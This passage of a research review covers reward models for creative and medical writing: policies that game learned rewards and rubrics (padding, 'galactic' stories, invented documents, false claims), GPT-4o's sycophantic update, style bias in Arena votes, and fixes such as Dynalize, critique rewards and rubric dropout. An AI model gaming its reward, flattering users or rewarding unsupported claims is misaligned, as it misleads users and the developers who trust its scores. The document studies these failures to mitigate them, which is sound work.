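The researchers also asked a much larger Qwen3 model to compare 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy. It chose the answer-only policy's story in 42 pairs, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval from 41.7% to 63.1%. The answer-only policy won 17 of 40 comparisons in one setting and 25 of 40 in the other. This result doesn't confirm a real advantage, but the sample is too small to rule one out. The check still involved no human readers.

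### Faults that spread through stories

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) examines what a policy learns to write when it exploits a reward model. The policy, a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, was trained for 200 steps against the scalar reward model that Fein and colleagues had trained on *LitBench*. At each step, it wrote 16 stories for each of 32 prompts.

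The reward kept rising, but the policy's score on a separate creative writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 out of 100 and fell to 54.8 by the end. By then, almost all its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The share of its reasoning that named the Reddit forum the prompts came from grew from 1% to 59%, although the reward model scored only the finished stories.

The researchers' remedy, Dynalize, adds penalties during training. Every five steps, a separate language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent stories and their reward scores. It looks for faults in stories that scored above the average for their prompt, because training reinforces those stories. If it finds the same fault in stories for at least two prompts, it writes a description of the fault. A second check discards descriptions that overlap with an existing penalty, and each round adds at most one new penalty.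 A smaller model then checks every new story for all the listed faults, and each one lowers the story's reward by 0.5 points. Dynalize removes a penalty once none of the sampled stories trigger it.

Dynalize found 15 faults in the creative writing run, including these:

| Fault | What happened in the stories | Step when penalty was added |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-profound dialogue | Characters exchanged dramatic lines that contradicted one another | 10 |
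| Garbled text | Stray foreign characters and broken phrases appeared in sentences | 15 |
| Excessive length | Stories ran well past 2,000 words, with extra scenes and epilogues | 25 |
| Cosmic stakes | A sheep turned out to be preventing the destruction of a continent | 40 |
| Philosophical lectures | Characters explained abstract ideas in long paragraphs | 55 |
| Instant conversion | An opponent gave up a firm position after one short speech | 95 |
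| Hidden heroism | A character's guilty act turned out to have saved many lives | 135 |
| Invented documents | System logs and classified files interrupted the story | 175 |

The length fault appeared even though Fein and colleagues had balanced their data for length. Their limit of 2,048 tokens is roughly 1,500 words, so a story of well over 2,000 words was longer than anything the reward model had learned from. Balancing the shorter stories could not ensure it would score longer ones sensibly. The same model had also done little better than chance on most tests involving AI-written text, the only kind a policy produces.

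With the penalties, the benchmark score peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5, 5.7 points higher than in the run without them. The reward model scored these better stories lower, averaging 10.93 late in training compared with 12.19 in the run without penalties.

These results rely on one run of each kind, and GLM 5.2 both proposed the penalties and graded the benchmark, so it may have rewarded stories for avoiding the faults it had proposed penalising. The researchers checked for this in a parallel experiment on counselling conversations, where two other language models also favoured the policy trained with penalties, but they report no such check for the stories. Some of the faults are also matters of taste. Novelists use invented documents and allegory on purpose, and the penalties apply even to stories that use them well.

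In the counselling experiment, Baldo and colleagues tested whether better training data would solve the problem. They added about 15,000 pairs that contrasted good replies with replies showing the faults they had found. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one (78.6% against 78.5%), and the policy exploited it too, mostly through different faults. One round of corrections was not enough, but repeated rounds might still work. Policies can also exploit written rubrics, so the problem isn't limited to learned preferences.

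### A narrower range of stories

A more accurate judge might not eliminate the shared opening line and the galactic stories, because a reward model scores one story, or compares two, without access to the thousands of others that the policy generates. The thousandth story with a certain twist can therefore earn the same reward as the first.

The training objective can amplify a slight preference. Suppose that the starting model writes two kinds of story equally often and readers prefer the first kind 55% of the time. The Bradley-Terry scores then differ by only 0.2. With a KL penalty of strength 0.1, a fully trained policy would write the first kind about 88% of the time. At 0.02, the usual setting in Raychev and colleagues' experiments, the figure would be more than 99.99%. Training usually stops before this point, but the model can still largely stop writing a kind of story that nearly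 half of readers prefer.

Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, changed the training objective to make a model's writing more diverse. They measured how much each training story differed from others written for the same prompt, and built this measure into DPO and a related method so that the policy would learn more from rare, high-quality stories. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the resulting texts were 23% more diverse and scored about 5% lower on quality, as judged by a reward model based on Reddit votes. Given a line about a newly crowned king shaking, GPT-4o mostly wrote about nervous rulers. A much smaller model trained with the new method also produced a dark fantasy about bear princes and a supernatural tale set underwater.

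More varied wording doesn't guarantee more varied stories. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that stories became less varied in their emotional course and in how they open, even when the training method was meant to preserve diversity.

How much preference training appears to reduce diversity depends on whether low-quality outputs are counted. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites an earlier finding that RLHF makes outputs less diverse than training on examples alone. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) found the same pattern when it ignored quality. When it counted only outputs that were good enough, models given further training were more diverse than base models, and those trained by reinforcement learning generally did better than those trained on examples. A base model may produce many different stories, but few good ones. These results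 don't conflict with the shared opening line, because a policy can get better at writing usable stories early in training and narrow its range later.

### Reported gains from pairwise rewards

Some papers report clear improvements from this training. In *UniCreative*, Wei and colleagues trained policies with the judge that writes its own criteria before choosing. For each prompt, the policy writes six responses. The judge compares each response with another of the six, and the response gains 2 points if it wins and loses 2 if it doesn't. The method needs no human-written example or absolute score, and the standard rises as the policy improves because each response is compared with the policy's own current work.

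The reward also includes fixed rules. Long pieces must begin with an outline and short ones must not. A piece that breaks this rule loses 5 points, which is more than the difference between winning and losing a comparison. Long pieces below a minimum length and short pieces above a maximum can lose up to 5 more points. Long stories lose no points for excess length, so these rules don't penalise the kind of padding that Baldo and colleagues saw.

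On WritingBench, a benchmark of 1,000 writing tasks, the largest policy (8 billion parameters) improved from 77.1 to 82.4 out of 100, and its score on literature and art rose from 73.7 to 80.8. The 1.7-billion-parameter policy gained the most, rising from 63.1 to 73.7. On short Chinese greetings, the share of the largest policy's responses rated excellent rose from 68.0% to 93.6%.

Language models graded all of these tests, and the judge had been trained on the same collection of greetings used in one of them. Wei and colleagues did not train a policy on the comparisons alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the rules about outlines and length. The greetings may have improved largely because the policy stopped writing outlines for them. The researchers' charts cover 80 training steps, during which the policy's word choices became steadily more predictable. They interpret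 this as the policy settling on a good approach, but it could also be an early sign of lost variety. Gao and colleagues' curves also begin with a real improvement, so a gain over a short run doesn't show what would happen with more training.

### Released systems

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

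OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour agreeable responses, and OpenAI believed that this reward, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

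Before release, automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' response. The preferences used to check the model may therefore have had the same bias as those used to train it.

This is good evidence that a reward based on what users like can contribute to a serious fault, and that tests based on the same kind of feedback can miss it. It is weak evidence about pairwise reward models, because a thumbs-up rates one response rather than comparing two, and OpenAI did not say what the main reward signal consisted of. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish results from training the model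 with and without the new reward, which would be needed to measure how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused.

Public votes provide more direct evidence about pairwise labels. Users of Chatbot Arena vote without knowing which two models they are comparing. In 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) tested how far style influenced the ranking, partly to explain why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. The researchers added style to the Bradley-Terry formula, treating length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages much like extra competitors with scores of their own. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes a version of the calculation. For length alone, it amounts to

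P(A preferred to B) = σ( s(A) − s(B) + γ × (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B) )

where s is a model's strength and γ is the effect of length. If two equally strong models write 600 and 400 tokens, the fraction is 0.2. With γ equal to 1, the longer answer would win 55% of the time.

Adjusting for style changed the Arena ranking. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* found that length had the largest effect of the style features and that formatting had a smaller one. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) found related patterns in about 137,000 French votes on 116 models, collected by the government-backed site Compar:IA. Bold text and a varied vocabulary were the features most consistently associated with winning, after controlling for the other features measured.

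A reward model trained on votes like these would probably learn to favour bold text, and more votes of the same kind would only make it more certain. But the votes don't show whether that would be a mistake. Bold text can make an answer easier to use, and models that format their answers well may also be better in ways the analysis doesn't measure. *What Wins a Vote?* notes that the earlier Arena study could not tell whether style was a bias or a real sign of quality. Arena similarly warns that positive tone, which it analysed later, may go along with better answers. Showing randomly chosen voters the same answer with and without bold text would test whether the formatting itself wins votes. Judging whether it should would require another measure of quality, such as how well people understood or could use the answer.

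## Training with critiques and rubrics

Votes, like other pairwise labels, don't record the reason for a choice. To supply it, researchers have tried training reward models on critiques, in which people explain their preferences, or grading responses against a rubric.

### Right choices for the wrong reasons

A generative reward model usually writes a critique of two responses before it picks one. Developers often train it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if its pick matches the annotator's label and 0 if it doesn't. A similar reward works well in mathematics, where faulty reasoning seldom leads to the right answer, but a random pick between two responses matches the label half the time.

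Suppose a judge can assess 60% of pairs correctly and guesses at random on the other 40%. Half of those guesses are right, so it picks correctly on 80% of pairs, and a quarter of its correct picks are lucky guesses. Training reinforces the critiques that led to those guesses as strongly as it reinforces sound critiques.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often models pick the right answer but give flawed reasons. They used HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which annotators explained their preferences, and counted a model's critique as flawed if its main arguments did not match the annotator's. When the models picked the answer the annotator preferred, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's critiques were flawed, as were 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 model's. In one example, a model chose the better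 of two answers about the French Revolution because of its structure, and described both as factually correct. The annotator had rejected the other answer for its historical errors.

A judge's critique can differ from one annotator's without being wrong. Two readers can prefer the same story for different reasons, and a judge might notice a real fault that the annotator missed. People can also be wrong about why they chose something, as the experiments with jam and swapped photographs suggest. Human critiques are therefore a more reliable standard for factual errors than for taste.

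### Rewarding the critique

Wang and colleagues' method, RM-NLHF, adds a bonus to the reward for a correct pick if the reward model's critique makes much the same main points as the human annotator's. A wrong pick gets no reward, however good the critique. GPT-5-mini extracts and compares the main points. In a check on 49 critiques, GPT-5-mini correctly told sound critiques from flawed ones 86% of the time when it had a human critique to compare with, and 49% of the time without one.

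Most preference datasets contain no critiques, so the researchers train a second model, MetaRM, to predict what the bonus would be. They keep updating it as the judge's critiques change. Giving the bonus only on pairs that came with human critiques did worse than giving no bonus.

The bonus raised a 7-billion-parameter judge's average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper lists the second figure as 64.8%, but that average leaves out WritingPreferenceBench, one of the judge's weakest results.) Accuracy rose by 0.4 points on LitBench and 2.0 on WritingPreferenceBench. A 32-billion-parameter version scored 74.9% on LitBench, up from 62.1% for the model it started from, but 61.8% on WritingPreferenceBench, down from 63.9%.

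EnGRICH, by Li and colleagues, makes fuller use of what a critique says. Its training data contains 12,000 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 with labels only. For each pair, one model lists the key points that a good critique should cover. Another checks the judge's critique and marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. If m points match, u are missing and e are incorrect, the critique's score is

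2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that gets three points right, omits one and misstates one scores 6 / (6 + 1 + 2) = 0.67. As in RM-NLHF, this score adds to the reward only when the model picks the correct response.

EnGRICH also uses the key points when all the judge's attempts at a pair are wrong. These attempts all earn zero, so the judge has nothing to learn from. EnGRICH then shows the judge which points it missed, without revealing the preferred response, and lets it try again. If the new attempt succeeds, it replaces one of the failures.

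The table compares methods on the same starting models. The means cover seven benchmarks, and the last two columns are for Gemma 3 12B. WQ-Arena contains the LM Arena pairs from the Writing Quality Benchmark.

| Training | Qwen3-4B, mean | Gemma 3 12B, mean | *LitBench* | WQ-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% | 67.0% | 59.6% |
| DPO on labels | 65.8% | 66.9% | 69.3% | 61.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on labels | 65.9% | 67.4% | 66.7% | 61.9% |
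| RM-NLHF | 66.3% | 67.2% | 67.2% | 61.5% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% | 69.6% | 65.2% |

EnGRICH gains about three points on average over reinforcement learning with labels alone. RM-NLHF gains almost nothing in this comparison. On *LitBench*, EnGRICH and DPO, which uses no critiques, differ by only 0.3 points on 2,480 pairs, which could easily be chance.

When Li and colleagues added a reward for critique quality, the Gemma model's share of correct picks with unreliable critiques fell from 25.8% to 17.1%, and its mean accuracy rose from 68.2% to 70.3%. GPT-5.5 classified critiques as unreliable by comparing them with human ones. Some of the improvement may come from another model's knowledge, because Qwen3.7-Max turned the human critiques into key points and marked the examples used to train the checker. Training the judge only to imitate human critiques lowered its *LitBench* accuracy,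 from 67.0% to 63.8% for Gemma.

Better critiques also seem to make better rewards. Li and colleagues trained a small policy for 100 steps against each judge. Training against the label-only judge lowered the policy's strict IFEval score from 84.8% to 83.7%, while training against EnGRICH raised it to 87.1%. On Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts, the policy's score rose from 15.2 to 19.2 with the label-only judge and to 21.4 with EnGRICH. In a similar test by Wang and colleagues, four language models preferred the policy trained with RM-NLHF in 52% of comparisons and the one trained with a label-only judge in 39%. The RM-NLHF policy also wrote shorter answers, so length doesn't explain its lead. Neither experiment used human readers.

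### Turning a rubric into a reward

A critique explains a choice after someone has read the responses, while a rubric usually sets out the criteria beforehand. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used language models to write a separate rubric, averaging 7.5 items, for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. The models had access to a reference answer, so many items are specific, such as whether the response recommends about 150 milliequivalents of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours.

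For each item, a judge decides whether the response meets it (c = 1) or not (c = 0). With w as the item's weight, the reward is a weighted average:

reward = (sum of w × c over all items) / (sum of w over all items)

Suppose a user asks for a story about a lighthouse keeper. The rubric has three items: the keeper receives a letter (weight 3), the keeper makes a difficult decision (2), and the story ends with the sea (1). A tight, well-written story that has the letter and the sea ending but no difficult decision scores (3 + 1) / 6 = 0.67. A rambling story that meets all three items scores 6 / 6 = 1, even if it covers the decision in one flat sentence.

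Gunjal and colleagues report relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The baseline is a policy trained on a judge's direct scores from 1 to 10. The best results came from a variant in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall score, which replaces the weighted average.

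A further experiment separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. All the rubric rows use the overall-score variant.

| What the judge had when scoring | Policy's HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with the reference answer | 35.9% |

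Giving the judge a reference answer helped about as much as giving it a rubric written without one. Stories have no reference answers, so the relevant comparison for fiction is between the first and third rows, which still shows a gain of 8.1 points on HealthBench. But HealthBench also grades answers by rubric, which favours policies trained to satisfy rubrics. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the trained policies, so the policies may also have learned to exploit its mistakes. These objections apply less to the smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond. Gunjal and colleagues did not compare their method with a reward model trained on preferences.

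### Rubrics trained on pairwise labels

Writing rubrics by hand is expensive, and rubrics from an untrained model may list criteria that have little to do with people's choices. Rubric-ARM, the method in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, alternates between training one model to write a rubric from the request and training another, the judge, to compare two responses using that rubric. The rubric writer gets a reward of 1 if the judge picks the response labeled as preferred, and 0 otherwise. The judge gets the same reward plus a bonus for addressing every criterion.

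In one test question, a user asks whether a thumb war is violent. One response discusses armed conflict and the other discusses the game. One reasoning judge chose the wrong response and another reached no decision. Rubric-ARM's rubric began with a hard rule that the response must address thumb wars, which ruled out the one about armed conflict. Across ten tests, average accuracy was 58.9% for an untrained Qwen3-8B that wrote its own rubrics, 70.1% for an earlier model trained by imitation and 74.8% for Rubric-ARM.

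No one checks whether the criteria are good, only whether they lead to the labelled choice, so the binary choice remains the standard. If annotators tend to prefer longer answers, training will reinforce a criterion that asks for "thorough detail". If they disagree about what makes a good story, the rubric writer still learns from the same pooled choices as a scalar reward model. A developer can at least read and delete an unwanted criterion, which is much harder with a preference hidden in a network's weights.

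Other methods depend on labels in similar ways. EnGRICH's list of key points has to rank critiques that led to correct picks above those that led to wrong ones. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the judge untrained but gives it a general guide to writing rubrics. Another model proposes edits to this guide, and a search keeps the versions that agree most often with human labels on about 2,000 pairs. This refinement raised accuracy on the RewardBench 2 test from 85.4% to 90.7%.

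### Comparisons with scalar reward models

Most comparisons between these methods and scalar reward models use public scalar models trained on different data. Wang and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter Skywork scalar model averaged 68.7%, compared with 63.4% for their own 7-billion-parameter judge. Their 32-billion-parameter judge reached 73.0%, slightly above the 71.8% of a 70-billion-parameter scalar model.

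Jia and colleagues come closer to a controlled test by using the same language model, Qwen3-8B, for both approaches. Skywork trained the scalar version on 26 million preference pairs, while the rubric version had no training as a judge and relied only on the refined guide.

| Test | Scalar reward model | Rubric judge |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, mixed abilities | 78.2% | 75.1% |
| PPE, people's preferences in Chinese | 76.4% | 73.5% |
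| RM-Bench, subtle differences in content | 82.6% | 92.4% |
| JudgeBench, complex reasoning | 73.4% | 89.5% |
| Mean | 77.6% | 82.6% |

The rubric judge has the higher average because of large leads on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, where careful reasoning should help most. The scalar model does better on PPE, the test closest to ordinary preferences.

Jia and colleagues also trained the same policy on the same prompts with each kind of reward. The policy averaged 68.4 on five benchmarks with a scalar reward model, 69.4 when a rubric judge scored one response at a time, and 71.3 when the judge compared two. More than 70% of the total gain over the scalar reward model came from JudgeMark-v2, which tests how well a model can act as a judge. The scalar reward did slightly better on EQ-Bench. The rubric judge had 235 billion parameters, so its size may also have helped.

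A policy trained with DPO on pairs labelled by Rubric-ARM scored 76.0% on strict IFEval and 59.5 on style-adjusted Arena-Hard, compared with 68.0% and 50.3 for one trained on pairs labelled by Skywork's public scalar model. The checklists of Viswanathan and colleagues had beaten Skywork's model on constraints but not on general helpfulness, while rubrics trained on preferences beat it on both. These results don't separate the effect of the rubric from that of the training data, and none compares a scalar model and a rubric model trained on the same choices between stories.

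### Higher rubric scores for worse answers

A policy can exploit a rubric when the judge gives credit for criteria that a response doesn't meet, or when the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues studied these two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results.

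With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the reward kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. At each checkpoint, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had just started to get credit. All three panel models rejected a growing share of these, from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for claims that the answer never stated, or accepted a related point in place of the required one.

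A better judge did not solve the second problem. The researchers asked the panel to compare the original model with the medical policy trained using GPT-OSS-120B. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but the same three models preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it. On seven-point scales, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its overall quality score fell by 1.02 points.

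The rubrics help explain this pattern. About 90% of their weight rewards an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% depends on being correct or avoiding a fault. It is easier to list what an answer should mention than every way it could mislead or bore a reader. During training, the policy met more of the criteria for including something (up from 27.6% to 42.5%) and slightly fewer of those for being correct or avoiding a fault (down from 51.6% to 49.6%). Its answers grew longer and contained more false claims.

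No doctors compared the two models' answers, and the language models that did may penalise length more than patients or physicians would. The same policy's scores on HealthBench's physician-written rubrics kept rising throughout training. But about three-quarters of the weight in those rubrics also rewards including information, so the rise doesn't show which assessment is right. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once.

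A rubric can also reward a false statement. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, had eleven language models write rubrics for questions that the supplied documents could not answer. One question asked for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", on the grounds that there had been no prevention trials. An answer stating that figure scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that the evidence gave no probability scored 36.

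An attacking model saw each rubric and tried to write a high-scoring answer. A rubric failed if an answer with unsupported claims scored at least as high as the honest one. Failure rates ranged from 8% to 26% on 150 tasks. On 45 tasks chosen for their difficulty, every model's rubrics failed at least 36% of the time, while rubrics based on a prepared list of permitted and forbidden claims never failed. The exact rates are uncertain because they depend on how unsupported claims are checked. When Qin and colleagues changed only the model or settings used for that check, the failure rate for the same 45 attacks and scores was 33.3%, 75.6% or 66.7%.

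### Making rubrics harder to exploit

Penalising faults can fix this only if the penalty outweighs whatever the padding helps a story to gain. Suppose the lighthouse rubric gains an item for avoiding padding, with weight v. The tight story now scores (4 + v) / (6 + v) and the padded one 6 / (6 + v), so the tight story wins only if v is greater than 2, the weight of the decision it left out.

Rubric items that penalize faults help only if the policy commits those faults. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfall items from their rubrics, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that language models are poor at predicting which mistakes matter. Penalties have worked better when researchers wrote them after seeing what the policy did. Baldo and colleagues did this for recurring faults in stories, and He and colleagues did it for false claims of compliance.

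In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep the rubric fixed but ignore a random subset of its items at each training step. They score all responses to the same prompt on the same remaining items, so the scores stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one item therefore no longer earns a reward every time. If two items measure nearly the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. A variant therefore removes similar items together.

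The researchers trained on one set of medical and scientific questions and tested on another. GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the gold evaluator. These are the gold scores of an 8-billion-parameter policy with and without dropout of about half the items.

| Test | Dropout | Best score | Average late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
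| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak by the end of training, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Stopping at the peak without dropout would have given a score of 67.5, much better than training to the end with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who can't tell when to stop training.

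Mahmoud and colleagues offer a way to find that point without a stronger judge. They have the policy write some answers with the rubric in its input, then compare how probable those answers are under the policy with and without the rubric. As the policy learns to follow the rubric, the two probabilities move closer together. When they stop converging, further training is unlikely to help. In all four main runs, this point came within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, while GPT-4o-mini's rewards kept rising until about the end.

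### From medicine to stories

Both main failures seem likely to carry over to fiction. It is easy to write rubric criteria for a twist, sensory details or a change in the main character, but a policy can meet all three without writing a good story. Padding, the worst fault in the medical answers, is also a serious fault in fiction. Criteria may also be harder to judge, because "the decision feels earned" is less definite than a dose of sodium bicarbonate. Factual errors and invented evidence matter less in fiction, though they matter a great deal in other kinds of writing.

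In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus to a rubric judge's score whenever a response contained a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. The policy exploited the bonus in six of eight runs, and it started sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good responses. On instruction-following tasks, it began exploiting a bonus for certain words at about step 116, but a bonus for self-praise only at step 478. A judge that overrates vivid imagery in stories could be especially easy to exploit, since good stories often contain some.

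The same experiment tested whether training on rubrics from other fields improves writing. The policy scored 4.5 on WritingBench before this training. Without any planted flaw, it scored 4.4 after training on instruction-following rubrics and 4.1 after training on medical ones. With a bonus for self-praise, the score after medical training fell to 3.3.

Rubrics trained on preferences have done somewhat better on writing, but the evidence is limited. Rubric-ARM picked the preferred text in 63.2% of WritingPreferenceBench pairs, ahead of an earlier rubric model at 60.3%. When it labelled training pairs for a 7-billion-parameter policy, the policy's score on creative tasks in WildBench rose from 50.1 to 55.2. A similar policy scored 39.0 on the Creative Writing Benchmark, barely above the 38.8 of one trained with the *Rubrics as Rewards* method. These benchmarks rely on automatic graders, which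 may also favour qualities that are easy to list.

For stories, critiques have one advantage over rubrics written in advance, because a critic can object to something that nobody expected. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) notes that free-text critiques can express more than coarse yes-or-no checklists but are harder to turn into a number. Both methods still usually produce a single number or a single winner.
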